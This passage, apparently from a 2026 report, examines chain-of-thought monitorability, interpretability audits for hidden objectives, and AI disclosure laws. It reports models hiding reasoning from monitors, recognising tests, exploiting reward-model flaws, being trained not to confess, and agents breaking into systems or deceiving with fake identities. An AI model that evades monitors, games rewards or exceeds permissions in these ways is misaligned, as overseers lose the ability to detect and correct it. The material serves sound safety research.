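A model might also switch to C by chance. If it changed 6% of its answers when asked again without a hint, about a third of those changes would land on any particular wrong option, which is 2% of all answers. The models Young tested switched to the hinted option in 20% to 45% of runs, so chance can explain little of the effect.

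How often those models acknowledged a hint depended a great deal on its content:

| Hint | Switched answers whose reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favours this option | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this option | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without authorisation | 79.4% |

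The models disclosed rule-breaking influences more often than social ones, which is mildly good news for anyone who reads the reasoning to catch misconduct. Young cites a more extreme case, in which R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

Faithfulness percentages depend heavily on the method. Young measured 74.8% for R1, almost twice the figure from Chen and colleagues, and suggests that more explicit hints, a more generous definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model account for the gap. Young's two judging methods also gave different results for the same Qwen3.5-27B transcripts, 68% and 99%. Neither R1 figure is a definitive measure of the model's faithfulness, and only comparisons within one set-up are very informative.

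Readers learn far less from a model's final answer than from its reasoning. Using a rough keyword count, Young found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but in only 28.6% of their answers. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Yet many customers of frontier models never see the full reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI shows them summaries, and several newer Claude models omit the reasoning by default.

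### Is written reasoning becoming less informative?

At first, models seemed to be getting better at reporting what influenced them. In early 2025, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* found that models trained to reason at length mentioned the cues that influenced them much more often than other models did. Newer models in two open-weight families also did better than older ones in Young's test. DeepSeek's V3.2-Speciale scored 89.9%, against 74.8% for R1, and Qwen3.5-27B scored 68.3%, against 56.3% for QwQ-32B.

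Evidence suggests that the most capable models of 2026 have become harder to monitor through their written reasoning. Researchers usually measure monitorability, which is how reliably an overseer can detect particular things about a model's conduct, such as an intention to cause harm. The system card for GPT-6 Astra reports a "substantial decrease" in what monitors can learn from its chain of thought, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to write down incriminating information. Earlier in the year, OpenAI had reported that reasoning models struggled to control their written reasoning when told to, which made it harder for them to hide anything there, but Astra is better at controlling its reasoning.

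Models can also solve harder problems than before without writing out their working. The UK AI Security Institute measured how hard a mathematics problem each model could solve this way. Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for earlier models, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a wider range of tasks and estimated roughly 15 to 40 minutes. That estimate is quite uncertain because Astra was near the limit of what the test could measure. The same researchers' median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, had been that models could pass seven minutes by 2028.

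Anthropic's models show a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) track these properties for the British institute. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, they report that many are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

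When a model becomes harder to monitor through its written reasoning, the causes are mostly ordinary steps in making a better model. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models whose initial training made them better at predicting text could do more reasoning without writing it down, and that some architecture changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase a model's control over its reasoning. The researchers call unwritten reasoning ability and control over reasoning imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models become more intelligent.

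This does not contradict Young's figures. A model can acknowledge a quiz hint more often while doing more of its other work without writing it down, and Young tested no closed frontier models. But for the models that matter most to a safety case, written reasoning was less informative at the end of 2026 than at the start.

### When a model has to write its reasoning down

Defenders of monitoring reply that reasoning text can be useful without being a complete account. Emmons and colleagues made this point in the title of their 2025 paper, "When chain of thought is necessary, language models struggle to evade monitors" (cited in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, 2026). Suppose an agent needs a 30-step plan to break into a network but can't work out more than five steps internally. It has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so the text is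 part of the computation, and a monitor that reads it sees at least some of the plan.

*Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that read a model's reasoning did better in practical settings than monitors that saw only its actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. OpenAI has seen no sign of Astra hiding messages in innocent-looking text, and suggests that the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need less reasoning.

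But as models get better at reasoning silently, fewer tasks require written reasoning. A harmful decision can also be a short step in a long task. An agent repairing a payroll program may need pages of written reasoning for the repair but none to decide to use a colleague's password. A developer who relies on the necessity argument would have to measure how much reasoning each new model can do silently, and then show that the harm in question requires more.

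Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called chain-of-thought monitoring promising but possibly fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. Developers may also be able to make models easier to monitor, and *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) sets out a training objective for this. It will be hard to distinguish a model that discloses what influenced it from one that has learned to write the disclosures its trainers reward. A fair test would use hints of a kind that never appeared in training and check whether the model discloses them when they influence its answer.

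### Features and probes

Researchers who distrust the text a model produces can examine its computation. As a model processes a passage, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which each layer of the network updates. Anyone with the model's parameters can record these numbers, but interpreting them is much harder.

The obvious place to start is the individual neuron, the network's basic computing unit, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it has to spread each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activation that correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or a rhyme. They train a second network to rewrite a list of activations x as a sum of patterns from a very large dictionary:

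x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Each d is a pattern, and each a is how strongly that pattern is present. Training reduces the error in this approximation and also penalises active patterns, so nearly all the a's are zero for any one token. The penalty tends to give each pattern a specific meaning. To find that meaning, researchers read the passages on which the pattern is most active and write a label. The label is their interpretation and can be wrong or too narrow.

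A probe tests only whether a model's activations can be used to distinguish two kinds of case, such as correct and incorrect answers. The researcher collects activations from both kinds and finds weights w and a constant b such that the score w·x + b, where x is a vector of activations, is high for one kind and low for the other. The score can then classify new cases. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites an experiment in which such a probe predicted whether a model's answer was right, although the model's written confidence was almost no help in predicting this.

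Probes take so little computation that they can run constantly, but they detect correlations. If all the test scenarios in the training examples involved passwords, a probe meant to detect when the model recognises a test might be detecting passwords instead. Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it.

### Tracing a circuit

Circuit tracing tries to show which features cause which others. The method in Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, works roughly like this:

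1. Researchers train a replacement for part of the model, built from features instead of neurons. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, had 30 million features.
2. They run a single prompt and add a correction for everything the replacement gets wrong, so that its output on that prompt matches the original exactly.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one, by multiplying its activity by the strength of the connection.
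4. They discard features with little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of them and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained.
5. They group features with related meanings and draw the result as a graph.
6. They suppress or swap features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

The last step is essential because the replacement could reach the same output by a different route. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, alongside a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. When they swapped the Texas features for California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", which a model that had only memorised the sentence would not be expected to do.

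Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they warn that their published examples are successes and capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The graphs show what information moves from one word to another but not why the model moved it. The correction in the second step can also be large. Without it, the best replacement for a small research model predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time, on a test that left out the easiest predictions.

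### How Claude added 36 and 59

Addition provides the clearest case of a model computing an answer one way and describing it another. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. Tracing showed two sets of features working in parallel. One estimated the rough size of the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60, and produced "the sum is near 92". The other handled only the last digits, using a feature that worked like an entry in a memorised table, where a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, these results give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

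When the model was asked how it got the answer, its explanation was that it used the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9, carrying the one and then adding the tens, but the graph contains no such procedure.

There's no reason to suspect deceit. The model learned to explain arithmetic from human explanations in its training data and learned to do arithmetic through the adjustment of its parameters, so nothing forced its explanation to match its method. This makes the example more worrying for anyone who hopes to check a model by asking it how it works. The answer was right and the stated method was valid, so someone marking the work would have found no error. The example casts less doubt on a chain of thought written before the answer, because the model can use that text as it works, whereas an explanation given afterwards can't have influenced the result.

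### Putting internal states into words

Feature graphs take an expert a long time to read, and several newer methods produce sentences instead. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in plain English. These oracles matched or beat earlier interpretability methods on auditing tests.

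*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that uses two copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second is trained to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Both are rewarded for a close reconstruction, so omitting important information from the description lowers the reward. In Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method found cases in which the model's internal state represented the situation as a test, although the model had not written that it was one. Anthropic's readouts for Mythos 5.2, discussed in the previous section, address the same problem.

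In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for concepts that a model is ready to put into words at a given moment. They found a small set of internal patterns, each linked to a word, which can be active while the model writes about something else. The model can report on these patterns and use them in reasoning it doesn't write out, but most of its processing takes place outside them.

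Fluent descriptions of activations are easy to believe, but they need checking as much as the model's own account does. The autoencoder's training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than true descriptions, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their audit findings with independent methods. Oracles often answer even when their confidence is low, without indicating it. They can also fail to mention a concept that is present in the activations, as *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes. An auditor who asks an oracle about deception and is told of none therefore can't conclude that it is absent.

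### Looking for a hidden objective

Testing whether such tools can expose a bad aim requires a model known to have one. Marks and colleagues made one in 2025, and Lindsey and colleagues describe how. Its training data included invented research about flaws in reward models, which developers use to grade a model's outputs. According to these documents, for example, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and poems that end with a verse about the poem. Further training rewarded the model for exploiting some of these flaws and penalised it for mentioning them. It then exploited others that this training had not covered, which suggests it had acquired a general aim of getting high scores from reward models, not just a set of habits.

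Lindsey and colleagues found a feature inside the model for the invented reward-model flaws. It was active in all 100 short prompts when they were formatted as a conversation with an assistant, but in only one of the 100 without that format. Suppressing this and related features cut the probability that the model would start the extra verse from about 48% to 12%. The chocolate habit, however, depended mostly on other pathways, so someone who watched only the features for reward-model flaws would have missed most of what produced it.

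This is good evidence that a hidden aim can leave a detectable trace and that researchers can show the trace affects behaviour. But Lindsey and colleagues knew what they were looking for, and the invented documents gave them a convenient label for it. An auditor of a new frontier model doesn't know whether there is anything to find.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to that situation. The researchers planted one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, in each of 56 models and trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator that didn't know the behaviour then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses. It was right in 35.5% of investigations with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% with its best tool, a second model that generated many varied prompts.

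Tools that used the model's internals did worse than that. They helped somewhat on one group of easier models, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but made little difference on some others. One method, which pushed the model's activations towards honesty, reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%. The poor results were partly due to the investigator, a fairly weak model that sometimes ignored a useful tool or failed to draw the right conclusion from its results. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later got better results on a different auditing benchmark, where agents with their autoencoder beat the alternatives and could succeed without seeing the flawed model's training data.

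How researchers planted the flaw mattered as much as the tools. When they used documents describing the behaviour, the best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time. When they used demonstrations and then trained the model harder to conceal the flaw, most of the advantage disappeared. Nobody knows which kind a naturally occurring flaw would resemble, if either. A success rate on planted flaws is therefore an estimate only for similar flaws. An unplanted flaw might have no convenient label, no single set of features and no behaviour that an investigator would think to ask about.

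### When an explanation counts as evidence

A plausible story about a model is easy to produce, so a safety case should accept one only if it passes three tests.

An explanation should predict behaviour that the researchers hadn't used to build it. The addition example does well by this standard, because the feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active in a table of astronomical measurements and in a journal citation, where the next number depended on such a sum.

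If an explanation is right, changing the supposed cause should change the output in a particular way. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "6 and 9" feature with one for "9 and 9", the model changed the year in the citation from 1995 to 1998, with the final digit the explanation predicts. They had fixed their labels before they ran the interventions, which kept them from choosing labels to fit the results. A specific change like this is much better evidence than a general disturbance, because pushing hard enough on almost any activation will change the output somehow.

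Finally, an explanation should cover enough of the computation to support the claim being made. A single pathway is enough to show that the model used last digits in one sum. The claim that a model has no hidden objective covers everything the model might do, so a single unexplained pathway could make it false. The corrections in circuit tracing give researchers a rough measure of what they've missed on one prompt, but no comparable measure exists for a frontier model's behaviour as a whole.

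### Can interpretability certify a model?

Many researchers in this field hope that people could one day understand a model's mechanisms well enough to certify that it is safe. This would help address the difficulties with behavioural tests, because inspectors who understood the whole network could check for a mechanism that changes the model's behaviour when it detects a test.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata makes the most optimistic recent argument, which he presents as a working hypothesis. He believes researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, without training a second network to untangle them. He thinks the field misread early evidence that neurons were hopelessly tangled. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an old image model, seemed interpretable, but with ordinary improvements to the architecture,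 99% to 100% of them are.

If he is right, coverage becomes a much smaller problem. But inspectors could know what each neuron responds to and still miss what neurons do in combination. They would also need to specify which combinations amount to deception. The same specification problem limits mathematical proof, and better tools for reading neurons don't solve it.

Anthropic's interpretability team had the long-term goal of understanding models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Lindsey writes that the team now concentrates on work likely to help within about 18 months, such as detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down and finding out why incidents happened. He attributes the change largely to urgency, which doesn't imply that full understanding is impossible. But a safety case for next year's model shouldn't assume that full understanding will arrive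 in time.

For now, the view that interpretability is one partial check is much better supported, but the check is still worth having. Suppose reviewers think there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious hidden flaw, and an audit would find 58% of such flaws without raising false alarms. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls to (0.2 × 0.42) / (0.2 × 0.42 + 0.8), or about 9.5%. If the audit would find only 20% of such flaws, because real flaws are harder to spot than planted ones, the chance falls only to about 17%.

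Positive findings are stronger evidence than negative ones. If an internal readout shows that a model is treating an exercise as a test, and an intervention confirms it, the result undermines the claim that the model's good behaviour will continue outside tests. A developer can then discount particular results, redesign the scenario or look for the training data responsible. Models' improving control over their written reasoning doesn't directly affect this source of information, although no one has shown that future training will leave it intact.

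## What developers disclose and what the law requires

Researchers can study a model's internal mechanisms only if they have its parameters, and most of the companies with the strongest models keep those secret. Outsiders therefore have to judge frontier models mainly by what developers publish, either by choice or because a law requires it. They need this information to find a weak step in a safety argument, as the reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case did. But disclosure alone is not evidence that a model is safe. A hospital could be transparent about the fact that its chatbot misses one emergency in ten, and the chatbot would still be dangerous.

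### How the transparency index works

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best-known attempt to measure disclosure. It uses 100 indicators to score companies that make foundation models, which are general-purpose models trained on broad data. In the third edition, from December 2025, 34 indicators cover what went into the model, such as data, computing power and labour. Another 30 cover the model and its tests, and 36 cover its use and effects, such as how many people use it and whether the company reports misuse.

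For the first edition, in 2023, the researchers scored ten companies using public information and let them contest the scores before publication. Since 2024, they have asked companies to submit their own reports and then discussed the scores with them. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Six of the 13, including Anthropic, did not prepare a report, so the researchers compiled one for each with the help of an AI agent and manually checked everything the agent found. Klyman joined Google in October 2025, after the team had settled the scores.

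A company generally earns a point for disclosing information, even when the information is unflattering. For example, one indicator is whether a developer discloses its policy on legal action against outsiders who test its models in good faith. As the indicator is worded, a company could earn the point even if its disclosed policy is to sue those testers.

The mean score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta were in the middle group, which averaged 36. Wan and colleagues suggest that these large companies want to avoid a bad score but have little reason to seek a very good one.

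Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used for training, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. Six companies, including OpenAI and Google, earned no points for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. Most companies reported tests of abilities and risks, but often without enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests.

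### Why the average fell

The mean score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, partly because the researchers scored a different set of companies. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, lists scores of 32, 26, 14 and 14 for the four companies that were not in the 2024 edition, a total of 86 points. All 13 companies together have about 529 points, which leaves about 443 for the other nine, or about 49 each. Leaving out the newcomers therefore removes about half of the 17-point fall.

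The researchers also added new subjects to the indicators and raised the standard for several old ones, so a company could lose points while publishing exactly what it had published before. High scores were still possible, since IBM and Writer both improved significantly on the stricter list. But the stricter list and the absence of five companies that took part in 2024 make the remaining fall hard to interpret.

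Whether companies submit reports also affects their scores. In 2024, companies used their reports to publish new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, which accounted for much of that year's improvement. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report then fell from 74% to 30%. A company that stops submitting reports will tend to lose points even if it hasn't withdrawn any information.

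Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its flagship model in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta lost 29 points and OpenAI 14, although both submitted reports. The evidence supports a real decline at several important companies, but not a 17-point decline across the industry. The scores also predate every frontier model of 2026 and the first American law to require this kind of disclosure.

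### What a system card leaves out

A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards, published at release. The cards for GPT-6 Astra and the recent Claude models cover tests of dangerous abilities, alignment, and resistance to jailbreaks and prompt injection, as well as the company's judgement of the remaining risk. Much of the evidence in the earlier sections, including results that embarrass the companies, comes from these cards.

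A long and candid card can still omit how much a safety test overlaps with the model's training data, and without that number nobody can check what the result shows. Suppose a 300-page card accurately reports that a model refused 1,990 of 2,000 dangerous requests, a failure rate of 0.5%. The developer trained the model to refuse such requests, and 1,800 of the 2,000 were near copies of its training examples. If the model refused all 1,800, its ten failures came from the other 200 requests, so its failure rate on unfamiliar requests, which an attacker will try, is 5%. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed this overlap.

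If the developer published the overlap, readers would learn that the model fails ten times as often as they had thought. They still wouldn't know why it failed on those ten requests, which is a question for interpretability research.

Some models have no card at all. California requires developers to publish a report only once they make a model available to a third party, so the requirement doesn't cover a model that only the company's own staff use. Large developers must send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in internal use, but the summaries are confidential. According to a California Legislature analysis of the bill, late amendments removed assessments of internal models from the public disclosures. The public is therefore entitled to know least about the strongest models at OpenAI and Anthropic, which worry some of the companies' own employees.

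### Reasons for secrecy

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets developers redact the documents they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

Of these, trade secrets are the easiest to protect while still allowing a check. Learning which data and training methods a company used could save a rival months of work, but an auditor can read the same records without revealing them to the rival. Illinois has chosen this approach. From 2028, its auditors will see unredacted documents, but the developer may require them to read on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking. The remaining risk is that an auditor remembers important details and later works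 for a competitor.

Publishing exactly how a company guards its model weights would help a thief. An outside specialist can inspect the defences and publish a conclusion about them without revealing the details, although each person given access is another possible source of a leak.

A card that printed a working jailbreak or a detailed question about making a pathogen would help people who want to misuse AI. Later models might also learn the answers from the card, which would spoil the test. OpenAI had a good reason not to name the browser and operating system that Astra broke into, but without the names readers have to trust its description of how hardened they were. A government evaluator with confidential access could check that description.

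None of these reasons applies to the omissions that most weaken a safety claim, such as the number of test runs, the error rate of the automated judge and the test's overlap with training data. Publishing these details would rarely help a competitor or an attacker. IBM's score suggests that much of the industry's secrecy is a choice, though IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which may demand more information than chatbot users do.

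Confidential access has a drawback too, because customers and independent scientists still can't see the information. They have to trust the reviewer who saw it, so that reviewer needs to be free to publish what they concluded and why.

### What four sets of rules require

Three American states have passed nearly the same law. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) came first. New York then rewrote its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act to match, through the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Governor Hochul signed the changes in March, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The third is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

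The European Union's AI Act sets duties for general-purpose models that are separate from its rules for high-risk systems in Articles 13 and 15. The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU, AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 | August 2025 for new models |
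| Who has duties | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | As in California | As in California | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
| What they publish | A safety framework, and a transparency report with each new frontier model | As in California, with the framework "in detail" | As in California, plus a redacted audit report | A summary of training content; under the Code, summaries of safety documents where needed |
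| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
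| Who checks accuracy | Nobody routinely; the attorney general can sue | Nobody routinely; a state office reviews incident reports and can make rules | An independent auditor, every year | The EU's AI Office can demand documents and test models |

The New York penalties come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), which also notes that Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires audits.

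The state laws make some false claims illegal. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, and a large one may not misstate how well it follows its own framework. Neither ban covers a statement that was reasonable and made in good faith, even if it overestimated a model's safety. The laws also define catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident involving weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes committed without human supervision, or a model that evades control. A false claim that a chatbot gives sound medical advice would usually fall under other laws.

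The transparency report itself need not contain much. Most of the required items are simple facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results and the involvement of outside evaluators. A system card that includes these items counts as the report. Developers may leave out the details that would let a reader check a result, such as those in the STREAM standard for biology tests. Illinois makes checking slightly easier by requiring the summaries in a machine-readable format.

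The threshold that determines whether a company has any duties is also hard for outsiders to check, because it depends on how much computing power the company used for training, one of the facts that companies disclose least. An outsider who suspects that a developer should have filed a report may be unable to show it. California's legislature seems to have foreseen this, because it told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year and to consider whether outsiders can verify them.

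### Incidents that nobody has to report

The three states share a definition of a "critical safety incident" that leaves out most of the incidents described earlier. It covers loss of control and the theft of or tampering with model weights when these lead to death or injury, as well as harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

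Claude's break-ins at real organisations and the OpenAI agent's breach of the Australian Medicare portal probably would not have been critical safety incidents under these laws. Claude's break-ins injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, and the same is true of the OpenAI agent's breach on the published facts. The definition covers deception of the developer, but in the British institute's test, Claude Mythos 5 used fake identities to deceive an outside software project.

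The deadlines also depend on what the company knows, so an incident that nobody notices has no deadline. California's 15-day period starts when the developer discovers the incident, and the 72-hour period in New York and Illinois starts once the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred.

The public will not see the individual reports either, because they are exempt from the states' public records laws. California must publish anonymised totals every year from January 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029. Those totals will count only incidents that meet the definition, so a state could report zero even in a year with many break-ins of the kind seen in 2026.

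### OpenAI's framework

OpenAI, for example, uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with both SB 53, as the company's required framework, and the EU Code, as the public summary of its safety framework. The document covers cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For most of these risks, OpenAI sorts models into three tiers of ability. The top cyber tier is almost identical to the Critical threshold that Astra reached.

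The framework contains some useful commitments. OpenAI commits to documenting why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold, which is close to a safety case with expiry conditions. It will also decide at least every six months whether to update the report on its most capable models, and will reassess the framework every year.

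Other parts of OpenAI's framework would be very hard to violate. OpenAI writes that it "may" seek the views of outside experts. It weighs all the available evidence together to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and sets no tiers for it, and most of its tiers for loss of control are provisional. OpenAI is being honest about the state of the science, and a precise threshold that nobody could justify would be worse. But SB 53 penalises large developers for failing to follow their own frameworks, and a prosecutor can't easily prove a breach when OpenAI has only written that it "may" do something.

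The law may even encourage vagueness. OpenAI designed the framework it filed under SB 53 to meet baseline legal requirements, and it keeps a separate Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go further. A company that breaks a promise found only in the second kind of document has probably not violated its SB 53 framework, though it could still be liable for a misleading statement. This gives every company an incentive to leave its firmest promises out of the framework that the law's fines enforce.

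### Trust without much verification

SB 53 draws on the principle of "trust but verify" from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a group that Governor Newsom convened after vetoing a stricter bill. The legislature dropped much of the verification. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 required annual third-party audits starting in 2030, a date that would have given an AI auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law has no audit requirement. Late amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that counts as a large developer, that is a cut from 2% of revenue to 0.2%.

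*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Whistleblowers could matter a great deal because they can compare what a developer published with what happened. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. Amendments to the bill removed this protection for contractors, and New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

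The most detailed guide to putting SB 53 into practice is *Trust but Verify*, published in November by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute. In it, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) present the law as a response to a dilemma: regulating too early may entrench bad policy, but waiting leaves people exposed to serious risks. They see the law's main purpose as producing evidence for later policy. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies verify their claims.

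How well California's law works will depend on choices the state has yet to make, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed the frameworks must be and how officials should sort incident reports. Singer and colleagues call the law a critical first step. They think California will have to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. One author now works at Anthropic and another at the state office that receives the incident reports, and one of the advisers now works at OpenAI, so the group knows the subject well but is not detached from it.

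The Carnegie report and the critique describe verification differently, and the text of the law supports the critique. The law requires officials to review incident reports and lets the attorney general sue, but it doesn't require anyone to test a model or compare a system card with the company's records. The Carnegie report's list of what California still needs implies much the same. The report argues more convincingly that published commitments are useful even without routine checks, because they give a whistleblower or a later auditor something specific to test. This is true only if the commitments are specific, so the level of detail in the frameworks is the most important open choice.

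From 2028, Illinois will require auditors to report whether a company has substantially complied with its own framework, describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. The company must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. An auditor can catch a developer that skipped a promised test, but a developer that faithfully follows a weak framework should pass, because the audit is about compliance. The next section discusses how independent such auditors can be.

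In November 2026, California released proposals that include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Monitors with enough access could examine the unreleased models whose risk assessments SB 53 keeps confidential.

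## Checks by outside evaluators

Outside evaluators test models, audit companies' practices and investigate incidents. Suppose a developer claims that its coding agents stay within their permissions. A tester gives an agent chances to exceed them and counts how often it does. An auditor checks whether the company's monitors cover every agent its staff use, and whether anyone reads the alerts. If an agent exceeds its permissions anyway, an investigator tries to find out what it did and why. A good result from one check doesn't imply a good result from the others, since a model can do well on every test even if the company's monitors are switched off.

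### What each check needs

Testers who see only a model's outputs can prove that it has a dangerous ability, but they can't tell whether it held back or recognised the test. Apollo Research (2026) therefore argues that evaluators now need deeper access, including "white-box" access to a model's internals.

An auditor needs access to a company's records, its monitoring systems, the models that only staff use, and the staff. Without interviews, the auditor can compare the company's policy with its paperwork but may never learn that engineers routinely work around the policy. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help outsiders find their blind spots.

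An investigator needs the model that caused the incident and its training records as well as full logs, because the logs show only what happened. Rerunning the model in the same situation shows how often the behaviour would happen again, and the training records may show where it came from and whether the next model is likely to share it.

The timing of outside evaluators' access also matters. Until recently, they often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). No pre-release test would have covered the main model in the Hugging Face incident, described below, because it was a prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release (OpenAI, *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*).

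*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it. Companies mostly grant access voluntarily, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side", an interviewee told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026).

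Evaluators therefore tend to give up some independence in exchange for access. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) places evaluations on a spectrum, from a company's own staff (first-party) through contracted researchers (second-party) to people with no contract with the company (third-party). Researchers with no contract can publish whatever they find, but they usually see only what any customer sees. Those given more access sign an agreement that gives the company some say over what they study and publish. Many evaluators described as "third-party" are therefore somewhere between second-party and third-party on this spectrum.

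### Four levels of assurance

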